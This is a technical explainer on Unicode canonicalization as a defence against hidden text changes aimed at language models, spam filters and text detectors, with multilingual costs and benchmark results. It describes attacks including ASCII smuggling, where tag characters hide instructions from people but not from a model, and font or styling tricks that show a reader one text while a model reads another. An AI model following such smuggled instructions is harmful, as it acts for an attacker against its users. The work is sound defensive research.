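Unicode has about 800,000 unassigned code points. They rarely deceive a reader, but they can disrupt a tokenizer. Later versions of Unicode also assign characters to some of them. Software built for version 17.0 treats a character added in 18.0 as unassigned and has no look-alike entry for it, even if newer phones display it properly.

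UTS #39 advises against private-use and unassigned characters in identifiers, but not in general text. A canonicalizer can adopt the same rule by replacing all such characters with a single marker. This closes the gap between releases, because new characters can't reach the model until the developer upgrades. Honest users also lose the new characters until then. For example, Version 18.0 adds currency signs for the United Arab Emirates, Oman and the Maldives, and a price with one of these signs would reach the model without its currency. This is a minor loss for a spam filter, but a payment system would need to upgrade quickly.

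### When the font or the page changes what people see

A canonicalizer changes only the string, so it can't fix a mismatch between the stored text and what the reader sees. A font can draw U+0061, the letter a, as any shape, and web pages, PDF files and many office documents can supply their own fonts. A document can therefore store one sentence in plain ASCII and display another. The stored text needs no foreign letters or invisible characters, so it passes every check on the code points.

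Page styling can have the same effect by making text too small or faint to see, placing it outside the visible area, showing passages in a different order or adding words that are not in the stored text. A person may then see a harmless page while a model reads something else, or see an offensive message that a filter never receives.

No improvement to the table can catch differences that come from the font. Suppose two documents store the same string x, but one uses an ordinary font and the other uses a font that draws the letters differently, so their readers see different sentences, A and B. The canonicalizer returns the same c(x) for both documents, and c(x) can't match both A and B. Any function that takes only the stored string has this limit, including a very capable language model.

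How much this matters depends on the channel. In a text message, the phone chooses the font, so the sender can't substitute shapes. A chatbot that accepts typed or pasted text also chooses the font for its own display, but the user may have copied the text from a page that showed something different. Systems that process web pages, formatted e-mail or PDF files are fully exposed. They need information from outside the string, which they can get by inspecting the fonts and styling or by reading the text from an image of the page.

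## What does it do to languages other than English?

A canonicalizer that folds look-alikes into Latin letters and deletes every invisible character barely changes English text, but in other languages it can turn one word into another, misspell common words or remove marks that carry meaning. Normalizing text by the rules of its own language, however, often improves the results of language software.

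### Words that turn into other words

The Russian word сор means litter. All three of its letters look like Latin ones, so a table that maps look-alikes to Latin letters turns it into "cop", which a model can tell from the English word only by context. Most Russian words change in part. Москва (Moscow) becomes "Mocквa", in which only к and в are still Cyrillic. The lowercase letters а, е, о, р, с, у and х make up about two-fifths of ordinary Russian text, so few sentences would stay unchanged.

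Folding Cyrillic letters into Latin look-alikes loses almost no information in purely Russian text, because nearly every letter has its own replacement and a program could reverse the change. The harm comes from the resulting spellings, which were rare in the model's training data. A developer could retrain the model on folded Russian, but then сор and "cop" would permanently have the same spelling.

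Some cleaning pipelines, such as the one in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, also strip accents, which can make different words identical. In Greek, only the accent distinguishes νόμος (law) from νομός (county), as Gorman and Pinter (2024) note in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*. In Fon, a language of Benin, *FFR v1.1* (2020) lists tó (ears), tò (sea) and tô (country), which all become "to". The words merge when a program deletes the accents after the normalization form NFD has split them from their letters. The paper attributes the merging to NFD, but NFD alone keeps the accents.

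NFKC causes collisions in mathematical notation in any language. It flattens superscripts, so 2⁵ becomes 25, and it turns 1½ into 11⁄2, which reads as eleven halves.

### Invisible characters with visible effects

Two invisible characters control how neighbouring letters connect. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps them apart, and the zero-width joiner (U+200D) indicates a joined form. Persian writers use the non-joiner inside words, usually between a stem and its ending, as r12a's *Persian (draft)* explains. In many Indian scripts, a sign called the virama removes the vowel from a consonant, which then often fuses with the next consonant. A joiner or non-joiner after the virama changes how they fuse.

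The Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala examples below come from the Unicode Consortium's security standard, and the emoji example comes from Di Cristofaro's *Data interference* (2025).

| Text | Invisible characters | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Persian for "a letter" | Non-joiner between two letters | Persian for "names of" |
| Malayalam for "eyewitness" | Non-joiner after a virama | A misspelling |
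| Sinhala for "Sri Lanka" | Joiner after a virama | "Sri" loses its proper shape |
| Face with spiral eyes | Joiner between two emoji | A face with crossed-out eyes, then a dizzy symbol |
| Flag of Scotland | Six tag characters | A plain black flag |

In the first three rows, the deletion changes what a reader sees. The canonicalizer therefore merges strings that look different, though it is meant to merge only strings that look the same.

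The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag, invisible tag characters that spell gbeng, gbsct or gbwls, and a final tag that marks the end. If a canonicalizer deletes the tags, all three become plain black flags. Other national flags are unaffected. Gabon's, for example, consists of two special characters for the letters G and A, which the rule doesn't delete. Attackers also use the tags to hide text, and the flags have set off false alarms in Microsoft's mail filter.

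Variation selectors also have everyday uses. One selects the colour version of a symbol such as a heart, and another selects the plain text version. In Japanese, selectors can specify the exact form of a character that a family or town uses in its name. A model usually loses little when they are removed, but a person reading the cleaned text might object to a misspelled name.

Arabic and Hebrew writers use three directional marks, mainly to put punctuation in the right place. In a Hebrew paragraph, "C++" followed by a Hebrew word displays as "++C", because plus signs have no direction of their own. A left-to-right mark (U+200E) after the plus signs corrects this. Deleting the mark doesn't harm a model, which reads the characters in stored order, but anyone who reads the cleaned copy will see "++C" again.

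In e-mail display names, the Unicode Consortium allows these three marks and no other bidirectional control. Unlike an override, the marks can't reverse the letters of an English word, but they can reorder numbers. If an English sentence has a right-to-left mark on each side of "10 20", the screen shows "20 10". A service could allow the marks only in text that contains right-to-left letters.

### What the multilingual studies measured

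The mildest operation, Unicode normalization, tends to help. A standard collection of parsed Hindi sentences encoded some letters in two ways, with a built-in dot or with a combining dot. Gorman and Pinter trained the same parser on the original text and on an NFKC-normalized version. The share of words that the parser attached to the right grammatical parent with the right label rose from 87.09% to 87.38%. The gain is small and rests on one score for each version, but normalizing the text took almost no work.

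Dropping diacritics can make text take far fewer tokens. In the tokenizer of the language model LLaMA, an Arabic verse took 62 tokens with full vowel marks and 28 without them. A Hebrew sentence went from 98 tokens to 42, but a Spanish one only went from 63 to 62. Arabic and Hebrew writers normally omit these marks, so stripping them does less harm in those languages than in Greek or Fon.

The effect on quality depends on which spelling a model was trained on. According to Gorman and Pinter, the translation system MarianNMT mistranslated the Russian verb па́дают ("they fall") as "grow" when it had a stress mark, but translated it correctly without one. It translated опа́ли ("they fell") correctly only with the mark. They also cite a study in which a medical model explained Romanian terms better without accents, which everyday writing often omits. These cases show that a single accent can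 change a model's output, but not how often this causes errors.

Lost marks are also hard to restore. Gorman and Pinter report that restoration programs get about 10% of words wrong in Hebrew and more than 40% in Vietnamese. So if a canonicalizer strips accents, a later component can't reliably put them back.

NFC and NFKC leave some identical-looking spellings distinct in the Arabic script, which many languages use with different alphabets. *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues, 2022) gives six ways of storing the Arabic word for "leader". Four of them look exactly the same, but NFC merges only two of these. The remaining differences come mostly from the letter yeh, which has several code points.

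No single table can give the right yeh for every language, because Persian, Urdu and Sorani Kurdish need the Farsi yeh (U+06CC), while Sindhi, Uyghur and Malay need the Arabic yeh (U+064A). Doctor and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for each language. *Beyond Arabic* (Gutkin, Johny and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source library with such rules for eleven languages.

Doctor and colleagues applied their rules to Wikipedia articles in eight languages. The rules changed 71% of lines in Malay and 69% in Sindhi, but only 0.2% in Urdu. Simple language models trained on the cleaned text predicted words slightly better. Their cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, fell by up to 3.5% for Malay and by about 1.3% or less for the other languages, with no clear effect for Kashmiri, which had very little data. The test used only sentences that the rules left unchanged, so the gain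 came from cleaner training text.

The researchers then trained models to translate into English, first one for each language and then a single model for four languages together. The scores are BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | Own model, original text | Own model, normalized | Joint model, original text | Joint model, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurdish | 10.7 | 15.6 | 13.0 | 18.5 |
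| Sindhi | 15.4 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| Urdu | 13.4 | 13.9 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Uyghur | 10.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 17.0 |

All four gains in the joint model are statistically significant. Among the separate models, only the Kurdish one improved clearly on every measure. The size of the Kurdish gain is a little suspicious, because only 329 of the 2,000 test sentences were in the Arabic script and the rest were in Latin letters. The significance tests account for the choice of test sentences but not for random variation in training, which could explain part of the difference.

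Some honest writers routinely use the wrong script. In *Script Normalization for Unconventional Writing of Under-Resourced Languages in Bilingual Communities*, Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos (2023) studied speakers of minority languages who type in the script of a dominant neighbouring language, such as Sindhi in Urdu letters. They imitated this by replacing letters in correct text, then trained a model to undo the replacement. For Sindhi with the heaviest replacement, the BLEU score against the original text rose from 19.7 before repair to 75.1 after.

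On five of the twelve datasets, however, the damaged text scored better than the repaired text. In these languages the two alphabets are so similar that the model introduced more errors than it fixed. A learned normalizer also lacks the finite table that made the robustness theorem's premise easy to check, so it can improve accuracy without giving a guarantee.

None of these studies ran a security table such as confusables.txt over Russian or Persian, so their support for normalizing text within a language does not extend to folding one script into another.

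### Folding only words that mix scripts

A gentler canonicalizer leaves a word alone if all its letters belong to one script. If a word mixes Latin and Cyrillic, it converts the word to Latin when every Cyrillic letter has a Latin look-alike, and otherwise converts the Latin letters to Cyrillic.

| Stored word | Result |
|---|---|
| pаypаl, with two Cyrillic letters | paypal |
| раураӏ, all Cyrillic | Unchanged |
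| сор, all Cyrillic | Unchanged |
| cор, with a Latin c | cop |
| cпам (Russian for "spam"), with a Latin c | спам |

For an English word, this rule guarantees the same result for any number of substitutions, as long as at least one original letter remains. An attacker who replaces every letter avoids the rule, so the guarantee now depends on a limit on the number of changes (a perturbation budget), which the full table did not need.

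This attack works only on words whose letters all have Cyrillic look-alikes, such as "paypal". The Unicode Consortium gives another example, ѕсоре, a Cyrillic imitation of "scope". The reverse can happen to Russian words made entirely of look-alikes. Replacing one letter of сор with its Latin look-alike makes the whole word convert to "cop". Words such as спам are safe because м has no Latin look-alike, so they always convert back to Cyrillic.

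The Consortium's test for mixed scripts also ignores characters that Unicode doesn't assign to any one script. These include digits and the mathematical alphabets, so "Circ1e" with the digit 1 and "Circle" in mathematical letters both count as single-script. Running NFKC first converts the mathematical letters to ordinary ones, but doesn't change the digit 1.

### Setting the target script by language

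An operator can instead choose the table based on a user's language setting. The setting is separate from the text, so hidden changes to the text can't alter it, and the theorem holds for each setting. With Cyrillic as the target, the Russian word сор stays the same, and any Latin look-alikes hidden in Russian words turn back into Cyrillic. But the English word "cop" also becomes сор, so users who write in both languages will still have some words changed.

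If the program has to work out the script from the message, hidden changes must not affect its decision. One safe method is to consider only letters without look-alikes in the other script. The Cyrillic letters д and ж have no Latin look-alikes, so an attacker can't add or remove one without a reader noticing. If a message contains no such Cyrillic letters, the program folds everything into Latin.

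Every hidden variant of an English message then has the same canonical form, even one that contains раураӏ. This closes the gap left by the word-by-word rule. The method still turns the one-word message сор into "cop", though such messages are rare. An attacker can also switch off the Latin folding by adding a visible Russian word, which is easy for a spammer.

The same approach doesn't work for languages that share a script. A text in Arabic letters might be Urdu, which needs one form of the letter yeh, or Sindhi, which needs another. The canonicalizer must therefore know the language. Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos call identifying languages in noisy text a challenging task, so setting the language explicitly is more reliable than detecting it automatically.

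### Keeping joiners only where they are needed

The Unicode Consortium limits joiners to three contexts in systems that allow them in names, and a canonicalizer for general text can use the same rules.

- A non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian.
- A non-joiner may follow a virama between two consonants, as in Malayalam.
- A joiner may follow a virama unless a dependent vowel sign comes next, as in Sinhala.

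The canonicalizer removes all other joiners. The 2026 revision is stricter than the Unicode Consortium's 2025 version, which also allowed marks between the non-joiner and the following letter in the first context.

English letters meet none of these conditions, so the program still deletes every joiner in English text and the guarantee there is unchanged. In Persian, a sender can add or remove a non-joiner at a permitted place, but this normally changes the shapes of the letters, so a reader can see it. Tamil is an exception. It needs a joining control in only one sequence, and the Consortium says most of the others these rules allow look the same with or without the control. A service for Tamil should allow only the sequence that needs it.

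Two non-joiners in a row look like one, but neither meets the condition, so a simple program would delete both and connect the letters. A correct program should first delete other invisible characters and reduce repeated joiners or non-joiners to one, then check the context.

Emoji need their own exception because these rules apply only to letters. A canonicalizer can keep joiners and tags that form a registered sequence, as it can with variation selectors. This leaves a small gap. As Di Cristofaro notes, a device without a picture for the whole sequence shows the separate emoji. On that device, the text looks the same with or without the joiner.

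### Refusing instead of rewriting

A system can also use the canonicalizer as a test, accepting a text only if the canonicalizer would leave it unchanged. At most one string from each equivalence class then gets through, so an attacker who alters a message gets either the answer for the canonical version or no answer. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's, under which the answer is always the same, but the system never passes on a word that the canonicalizer has corrupted.

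Whether a refusal defeats the attacker depends on the attacker's aim. Refusal stops a spammer, whose message has to arrive, but it helps someone who wants to keep a page out of a search index, because a refused page is as hidden as a misread one.

For names, the Unicode Consortium suggests a "soft no", which the user can appeal by giving more information. Its "highly restrictive" level allows a single script, or Latin with the characters of Japanese, Korean or Chinese. Its "moderately restrictive" level also allows Latin with any one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek. Both levels reject playful names such as Toys-Я-Us and HλLF-LIFE, but accept ѕсоре, because all its letters are Cyrillic.

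A further optional check accepts a string only if a single language uses all its letters. It would reject the Consortium's example сігсӀе, an imitation of "circle", because і and Ӏ come from different alphabets. It would accept ѕсоре, whose letters all occur in Macedonian. It would also reject ordinary text by many of the people Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos studied, who mix letters from neighbouring alphabets without intending to deceive.

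### English-only and multilingual services

A service that actually handles only English should fold all look-alikes. A simple table gives it the full guarantee, and the losses are mainly in quoted foreign words. French and Polish names keep their accents if the canonicalizer doesn't strip them. The risk is that people write to "English-only" services in other languages, and an accuracy test on English messages will not show how badly the system handles those messages.

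Folding all look-alike characters into Latin is a poor choice for a multilingual service because it damages a large share of Russian words to stop attacks that mostly imitate English ones. Gorman and Pinter recommend applying one normalization form consistently and, in most cases, keeping diacritics. They were concerned with accuracy and did not consider attackers, so their advice needs to be combined with the script-aware rules. For a mix of English and Russian messages, the message-level rule protects those written entirely in English and leaves nearly all Russian text intact.

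Another compromise is to keep two copies of the text. For identifiers, the Unicode Consortium distinguishes a display format, which preserves what the user typed, from a comparison format, which folds differences such as capitals and full-width letters. A multilingual service could run its spam filter on a folded copy and give the preserved text to a language model. The full guarantee would then cover only the filter's verdict, and the filter and the model would receive different text.

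## Does it work when tested, and what does it cost?

Canonicalization removes nearly all the damage from the hidden changes it covers, and on English text it lowers accuracy only slightly. In one large test, a detector of machine-written text did as well on text with look-alikes or zero-width spaces as on unaltered text. But in many such tests the defence already covers the attacker's look-alikes, so the results are weak evidence of how well it works against an attacker who chooses others.

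### Rendering the text and reading it back

The 2021 study *Bad Characters* tested one general defence, optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image. A program applied the control characters in each sentence, drew the result in the font Unifont, and read the image with Tesseract, an OCR program the team had tuned to that font. The team then ran the recovered text through Facebook's English–French translation model.

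The team tested this defence on the 500 altered sentences it had already made for each kind of attack. The defence stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most homoglyph attacks. It also lowered the baseline BLEU score by 6.2% because Tesseract sometimes misread ordinary text. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often, so the defence weakened as their number grew.

An OCR program that always reads the same picture the same way is a canonicalizer. Two strings that produce identical pixels give identical text, so the theorem covers them without a list of look-alikes. It does not cover homoglyphs that differ by even a few pixels. Ordinary canonicalization also contributed, since the program resolved the control characters before drawing the text.

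The attacks came from a search against the undefended model, so nobody had looked for sentences that would fool the OCR program and the translator together. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) searched for such sentences in *When Vision Fails*. They added up to five combining marks, such as small accents, to each text, with the same search settings as the 2021 attacks. The OCR program was Microsoft's TrOCR. They also attacked two systems that need no OCR: a German–English translator by Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) that reads pictures of text directly, and Google's CANINE, which reads code points without a tokenizer.

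| System | Measure | Unaltered | Up to five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation after OCR | chrF (overlap of character sequences) | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Toxicity classifier after OCR | Correct verdicts | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| Image-reading translator | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, question answering | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

People read the altered text without much trouble. Of 194 participants, between 93.3% and 97.9% correctly retyped the sample sentences without the accents. The marks are visible, so this attack falls outside the strict definition of a hidden change, but readers can ignore them.

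Boucher and colleagues recommend canonicalizing text by deleting the combining marks U+0300 to U+036F before drawing the text for OCR. This range covers only 112 of the 256 combining marks they count in Unicode, and the rule misses accented letters stored as a single code point, such as é, unless NFD splits them first. Deleting accents also merges different words in languages such as Greek and Fon.

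OCR also has practical drawbacks. The developer must choose a font and size and split long texts across fixed-size images. The model may misread a word that is split between two images.

### Rules for Facebook posts

Bhalerao and colleagues tested their rules on a classifier for engagement bait, posts that ask people to like, comment or share. Their canonicalizer combines version 8.0.0 of confusables.txt with 38 character combinations that imitate 18 characters, such as `/\` for A.

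For the test, they altered every word longer than two characters with one of ten kinds of edit, chosen at random. The canonicalizer covers two of the ten, single look-alikes and imitative combinations, and their separate rule for characters inserted between letters covers three more. The rules don't address the other five, which include swapped letters, neighbouring-key typos and repeated vowels. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FastText represents words through their fragments.

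| Classifier | Original, no rules | Original, with rules | Altered, no rules | Altered, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.612 | 0.649 |
| FastText, 5,000 training posts | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.632 | 0.723 |
| FastText, 10,000 training posts | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.751 |

The rules recovered about three-quarters of the performance that the larger FastText classifier had lost under attack, but only 37% of what BERT had lost. The recovery was incomplete at least partly because the rules did not cover half of the edit types. On the original English posts, the rules changed the AUC by at most 0.002, no more than it varied between runs.

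In these results, the rules mattered more than the learned word representations that Bhalerao and colleagues proposed. With the rules, ordinary FastText scored 0.723 or 0.751 on altered posts, while the new representations scored 0.673. The classifier tests always used both rules together, so they don't show how much the canonicalizer contributed.

### Should the training data go through the canonicalizer?

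Bhalerao and colleagues applied their rules to both the training posts and the test posts. *DeBERTa-ConPara*, the work on detecting machine-written text, treats these as separate choices. Its developers trained a detector on raw or canonicalized text, then ran each version on raw or canonicalized input. They tested these combinations on 672,000 texts from RAID, a public benchmark with eleven kinds of attack, whose organisers keep the test answers secret.

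The scores are the percentage of machine-written texts the detector caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones. They come from the version without extra handcrafted language features. Adding those features lowered the score in every setting.

| Training text | Input at inference | All test texts | Unaltered texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicalized | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| Canonicalized | Canonicalized | 94.52% | 95.44% |
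| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Raw | Canonicalized | **96.57%** | 96.98% |

Detection is worst when the training data is canonicalized but the input is not, because the detector has not been trained on the hidden changes in that input. A model trained this way caught 11.05% of texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces.

Canonicalizing the training data also removes examples. RAID stores each article in an original version and several attacked versions. Three of the attacks only swap in look-alikes, insert zero-width spaces or change ordinary spacing, so canonicalization turns those versions back into exact copies of the original, which the developers' procedure then deletes as duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 rows, 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. This leaves the detector with less training data and no examples of these attacks.

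The abstract compares the 11.05% and 1.12% detection scores with a score of 96.98% for both attacks after canonicalization. But the two low scores come from a model trained on canonicalized text, while the 96.98% comes from one trained on raw text. A fairer comparison uses only the model trained on raw text. Canonicalizing its input raised detection from 85.78% to 96.98% for homoglyphs and from 73.80% to 96.98% for zero-width spaces.

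The benefit of training on raw data is less certain. When the input was canonicalized, the raw-trained model scored 2.05 points higher, but each setting had a single training run, and three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 10.68 points. The evidence against canonicalizing only the training data is much stronger, since doing so lowered the score by 14.3 points without the extra features and 18.05 with them.

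Running the same trained model on unaltered text with and without canonicalization shows the effect of canonicalizing the input. On RAID, it lowered the score of the model trained on raw text from 97.17% to 96.98%. On two other collections without Unicode attacks, that model's detection rates with and without the canonicalizer agreed to four decimal places. All of this text was English, and the pipeline strips accents, so these results do not carry over to languages that need accents.

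### A larger table can do more harm

*Attacking Only Half the Data* measured how much of an attack a canonicalizer reverses and how often it changes honest text. For zero-width characters, cleaning restored 97% of the attacked documents byte for byte, with almost no trade-off between the two. For homoglyphs, the result depended on which character-mapping table the canonicalizer used.

| | Small curated table | Full UTS #39 list |
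|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered RAID documents rewritten | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors with more false accusations on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The larger list removed more substitutions but did not restore detection. With the smaller table, detection of texts with homoglyphs returned to 86% to 104% of its original level, except on one dataset, where recovery was only 16% to 91% because the homoglyph attack also replaced words.

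A developer who compared the two tables only by the share of look-alikes removed would choose the one that leads to more false accusations. An operator can measure rewritten documents and false accusations on ordinary text, without simulating an attack.

### When the attack and the defence share a table

Suppose an attack uses a set A of look-alike pairs and the canonicalizer merges the pairs in a set D. If D contains every pair in A, each altered text has the same canonical form as its original. By the theorem, any model's score under attack must then equal its score on canonicalized clean text. Running the experiment can reveal a programming error, but not how the system would handle a pair outside D.

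Perfect recovery is often a sign that the test used only characters the canonicalizer already covers. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, the scores for homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and unaltered text are all exactly 96.98%, as the theorem predicts when the canonicalizer covers everything the attack uses. This result confirms that the pipeline works on RAID's attacks, but it doesn't show how the pipeline would handle look-alikes missing from its table.

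The problem is milder for invisible characters, because Unicode's own properties identify most of them.

Knowing the test can help a developer even without a shared file. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) describes a sanitizer that applies NFKC, removes invisible characters, folds Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, and includes rules for suspicious sentences. Its developers wrote it with the test attacks in mind. It cut the success rate of Unicode tricks from 36.2% to 2.3%, and they acknowledge that its advantage on those tricks shows how much the results depend on what the author knew.

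A table with high average coverage can still leave many messages only partly repaired. If a table reverses 98% of substitutions and a message contains 20 of them, chosen at random, the chance that the table repairs all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About a third of such messages would still reach the model with at least one look-alike letter.

### A test that would avoid the flaw

A fair test needs look-alikes that the developer did not use to build the table. It could proceed as follows.

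1. The developer fixes the canonicalizer, its data files and the model before anyone prepares the attack.
2. A separate team draws characters in the fonts that the service's users see, and collects close matches to common letters without consulting the table.
3. Readers look at the altered words at normal size, and the team keeps only substitutions that they fail to notice.
4. The team searches for the most damaging text against the canonicalizer and model together, with a stated number of queries.
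5. The report gives separate scores for listed and unlisted look-alikes, and for unaltered text in every language the service handles.

The fourth step matters because an attack made for an undefended model uses changes that the canonicalizer reverses. The 2021 OCR test lacked this step. The 2023 accent attacks are an example of what a search against the defence can find.

In an easier version of the test, the developer builds the table from Unicode 17.0, and the attacker uses pairs that version 18.0 added, such as ¡ for i and the Korean letter ㅇ for o. Volunteers reported those pairs independently of the model, so the test would measure how a canonicalizer handles look-alikes that its table does not yet include. It would still underestimate a determined attacker, who can use pairs that nobody has reported.

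### Models that read text as images

Models that read text as images can handle homoglyphs without a mapping table, because a homoglyph looks nearly the same as the original letter in an image. Salesky, Etter and Post used this approach for translation, PIXEL later extended it to general language tasks, and recent work has applied it to text generation and speech.

*MIXAR* (2026) describes a multilingual model that generates text from pictures of its input. On two English benchmarks, LAMBADA and bAbI, look-alike substitution reduced its accuracy less than that of models with tokenizers. Even when the attack replaced every letter that had a look-alike, the input picture barely changed. However, the look-alikes came from the fonts supplied with the model, which is another form of the shared-table problem. The test favours characters that match in those fonts, but other characters may look alike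 in a reader's font.

*Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) also reports better resistance to spelling noise, using a model that renders each token as an image. However, the test kept the token boundaries from the clean sentence. In real use, a changed letter usually alters those boundaries, so the experiment leaves out one of the main ways hidden changes do harm.

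*Pixel-TTS* (2026) compared two programs that read text aloud, one given characters and the other given pictures of the text. As more letters were replaced, the character-based program's word error rate rose from 26.67% to 119.55%, which can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The picture-based program was much more robust, with its rate rising from 5.00% to 34.88%.

*Pixel-KWS* (2026) tested programs that detect a typed keyword in a recording. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common. Look-alike characters in the keyword raised this rate by 25.2 and 31.3 points on two test sets for a model that reads the keyword as characters, and by 2.2 and 11.2 points for a model that reads it as an image.

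These experiments compare image-reading models with character-reading models that receive uncleaned text. The keyword test used only ten kinds of homoglyph substitution, all of which a ten-line table could reverse. If the text first passed through that table, the character-reading model would lose no points, whereas the image-reading model lost up to 11.2.

Image-reading models should handle unlisted look-alikes better than a table, which can't repair them, but none of these experiments isolates that case. *When Vision Fails* also showed that five small accents more than halved the score of the image-reading translator. A system could use a canonicalizer to remove the listed changes and an image-reading model to handle the rest, but only the canonicalizer would come with a proof.

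### Training on perturbed text

Developers can also include altered examples in the training data. Bhalerao and colleagues compared this with their rules. A FastText classifier trained on 5,000 original and 5,000 altered posts scored 0.649 on altered posts, while one trained on 10,000 originals scored 0.635. Adding the rules to the second classifier raised its score to 0.751.

Homoglyphs have remained difficult in later tests. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a contest on RAID in which teams had the code that generated the attacks. The two winning teams caught 97.7% of the machine-written texts overall, but homoglyphs were the hardest attack to defend against, with a detection rate of 49.2%, compared with 60.6% for paraphrases and 61.3% for synonyms. The organisers concluded that, even with the attack code, it is difficult to build a model that resists homoglyphs without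 preprocessing or normalization.

*Modeling the Attack* (2025) found a smaller gap of the same kind. Its detector, trained on pairs of original and altered texts, had an AUC of about 0.998 on simple character edits but 0.967 on homoglyphs. When the attack mixed several kinds of character edit, the detector caught only 59.3% of machine-written texts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* found that such training gives limited protection against kinds of attack the model has not seen. The researchers retrained a BERT spam filter only on examples with inserted characters and compared it with a filter trained on every kind of attack. The gap in accuracy was at most 2.3 points on five other edits of the same general kind and 4.0 points on reordering. On homoglyphs, retraining raised accuracy from 41.3% to 79.7%, still 19.8 points behind the fully trained filter.

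More altered training data can also make a model worse on other datasets. Training *DeBERTa-ConPara* on about six times as many RAID examples raised detection on that benchmark by 0.55 points but lowered it by 3.42 points on MAGE, a separate collection.

If a canonicalizer runs first, it replaces every look-alike in its table before the text reaches the model, so also training the model on those characters can't improve its results under attack. Training on altered text is still useful for changes the canonicalizer doesn't undo, such as ordinary typos and look-alikes missing from its table.

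## Where in a system must canonicalization run?

Canonicalization must run before the first component that makes a decision about the text, and every later component must read only its output. The theorem's guarantee covers anything that depends only on the canonical string, so it does not cover a component that still reads the raw text. Links and program code need different treatment because browsers and compilers act on the original characters.

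### When the filter and the model read different strings

Suppose a mail service runs a spam filter on each message and then has an AI assistant summarise it. The developer can put the canonicalizer in front of both, one or neither.

| Filter reads | Assistant reads | What hidden changes can do |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical text | Canonical text | Nothing, for the changes the canonicalizer covers |
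| Canonical text | Raw text | Give the assistant content that the filter never received |
| Raw text | Canonical text | Hide a banned word from the filter, which the assistant then reads whole |
| Raw text | Raw text | Mislead either component |

Canonicalizing only the filter's copy of a message can be worse than not canonicalizing at all. Most Unicode tag characters mirror ASCII characters; U+E0041, for example, corresponds to A. In an attack known as ASCII smuggling, an attacker uses them to write instructions that a person can't see but a language model may read and follow. A canonicalizer in front of the filter deletes these instructions, and the filter correctly classifies the remaining text as harmless. The assistant then receives the raw message with the instructions still in it. Without the canonicalizer, the filter might have detected them.

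### What tokenizers clean up on their own

Software defaults can produce this mismatch without anyone choosing it. In a popular tokenizer library, the normalizer cleans text before tokenization. Hugging Face's *Components*, part of the library's documentation, describes this step as optional, so each model's developers decide whether to include it.

| Tokenizer | Cleaning before tokenization | Hidden changes it reverses |
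|---|---|---|
| BERT, default settings | Deletes control, format, unassigned and private-use characters, then strips accents and converts to lowercase | Most invisible insertions |
| SentencePiece, default settings | Applies a variant of NFKC and tidies spaces | Full-width letters and similar variants |
| Qwen-7B | Applies NFC | Alternative spellings of accented letters |
| OpenAI's tiktoken | None | None |

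The BERT code in *tokenizers 0.22.2* removes zero-width characters, bidirectional controls and tag characters. This probably explains why invisible characters had no effect on the BERT entity recogniser and the DistilBERT sentiment model in the 2021 experiments. But the code deletes backspaces and bidirectional controls without applying their effects. Unicode classes variation selectors as combining marks, so only the accent-stripping step removes them. By default, that step runs only in models that lowercase text.

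SentencePiece, another common tokenizer library, stores its normalization rule in the model file, so two models built with it can treat the same message differently. *Use custom normalization rule* lists an "identity" setting that leaves text unchanged and says the default doesn't fully implement NFKC. Developers can also supply their own replacement table, which could include look-alikes. That table would help only the model that uses it, because keyword rules and search indexes would still receive the raw text.

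The code for Qwen-7B, a Chinese language model, applies NFC before encoding. OpenAI describes tiktoken's method as "reversible and lossless", meaning the tokens can reproduce the original text exactly, so every hidden character reaches the model. None of the four tokenizers maps Cyrillic а to Latin a by default.

A BERT-based filter in front of a model that uses tiktoken is exposed to ASCII smuggling because the filter's tokenizer deletes a hidden sentence that the model's tokenizer passes on to the model. Running one canonicalizer before both tokenizers removes the difference.

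### Converting after the check

A system fails when it checks text before canonicalizing it, even if every component eventually works on canonical text. The non-profit organisation MITRE lists this error in its public catalogue of software weaknesses as *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize". Its example is a program that opens only files whose path begins with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes the test, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so canonicalization turns it into "/", the top of the file system. MITRE advises developers to decode and canonicalize input before validating it, and never to decode it twice.

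Unicode normalization causes the same fault because NFKC can turn a permitted character into a forbidden one. Many web forms reject the character < because it can start a piece of code. The full-width version ＜ (U+FF1C) is a different code point, so it passes. If a later component applies NFKC, it converts ＜ to < after the check has finished.

*Host/Split* (Birch, 2019) documented this fault in web addresses. Software converts international domain names to ASCII before looking them up, starting with a normalization similar to NFKC. Many programs ran their security checks before this conversion.

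| Stage | Text | Site |
|---|---|---|
| At the security check | example.org／x.example.com | Part of example.com |
| After normalization | example.org/x.example.com | example.org |

The checking program treats the full-width slash (U+FF0F) as part of the site name, but normalization turns it into an ordinary slash, which ends the name and begins the path. Birch lists 15 characters that can divide an address this way because their normalized forms contain a slash, question mark, hash or at sign. One is ℀, which becomes "a/c".

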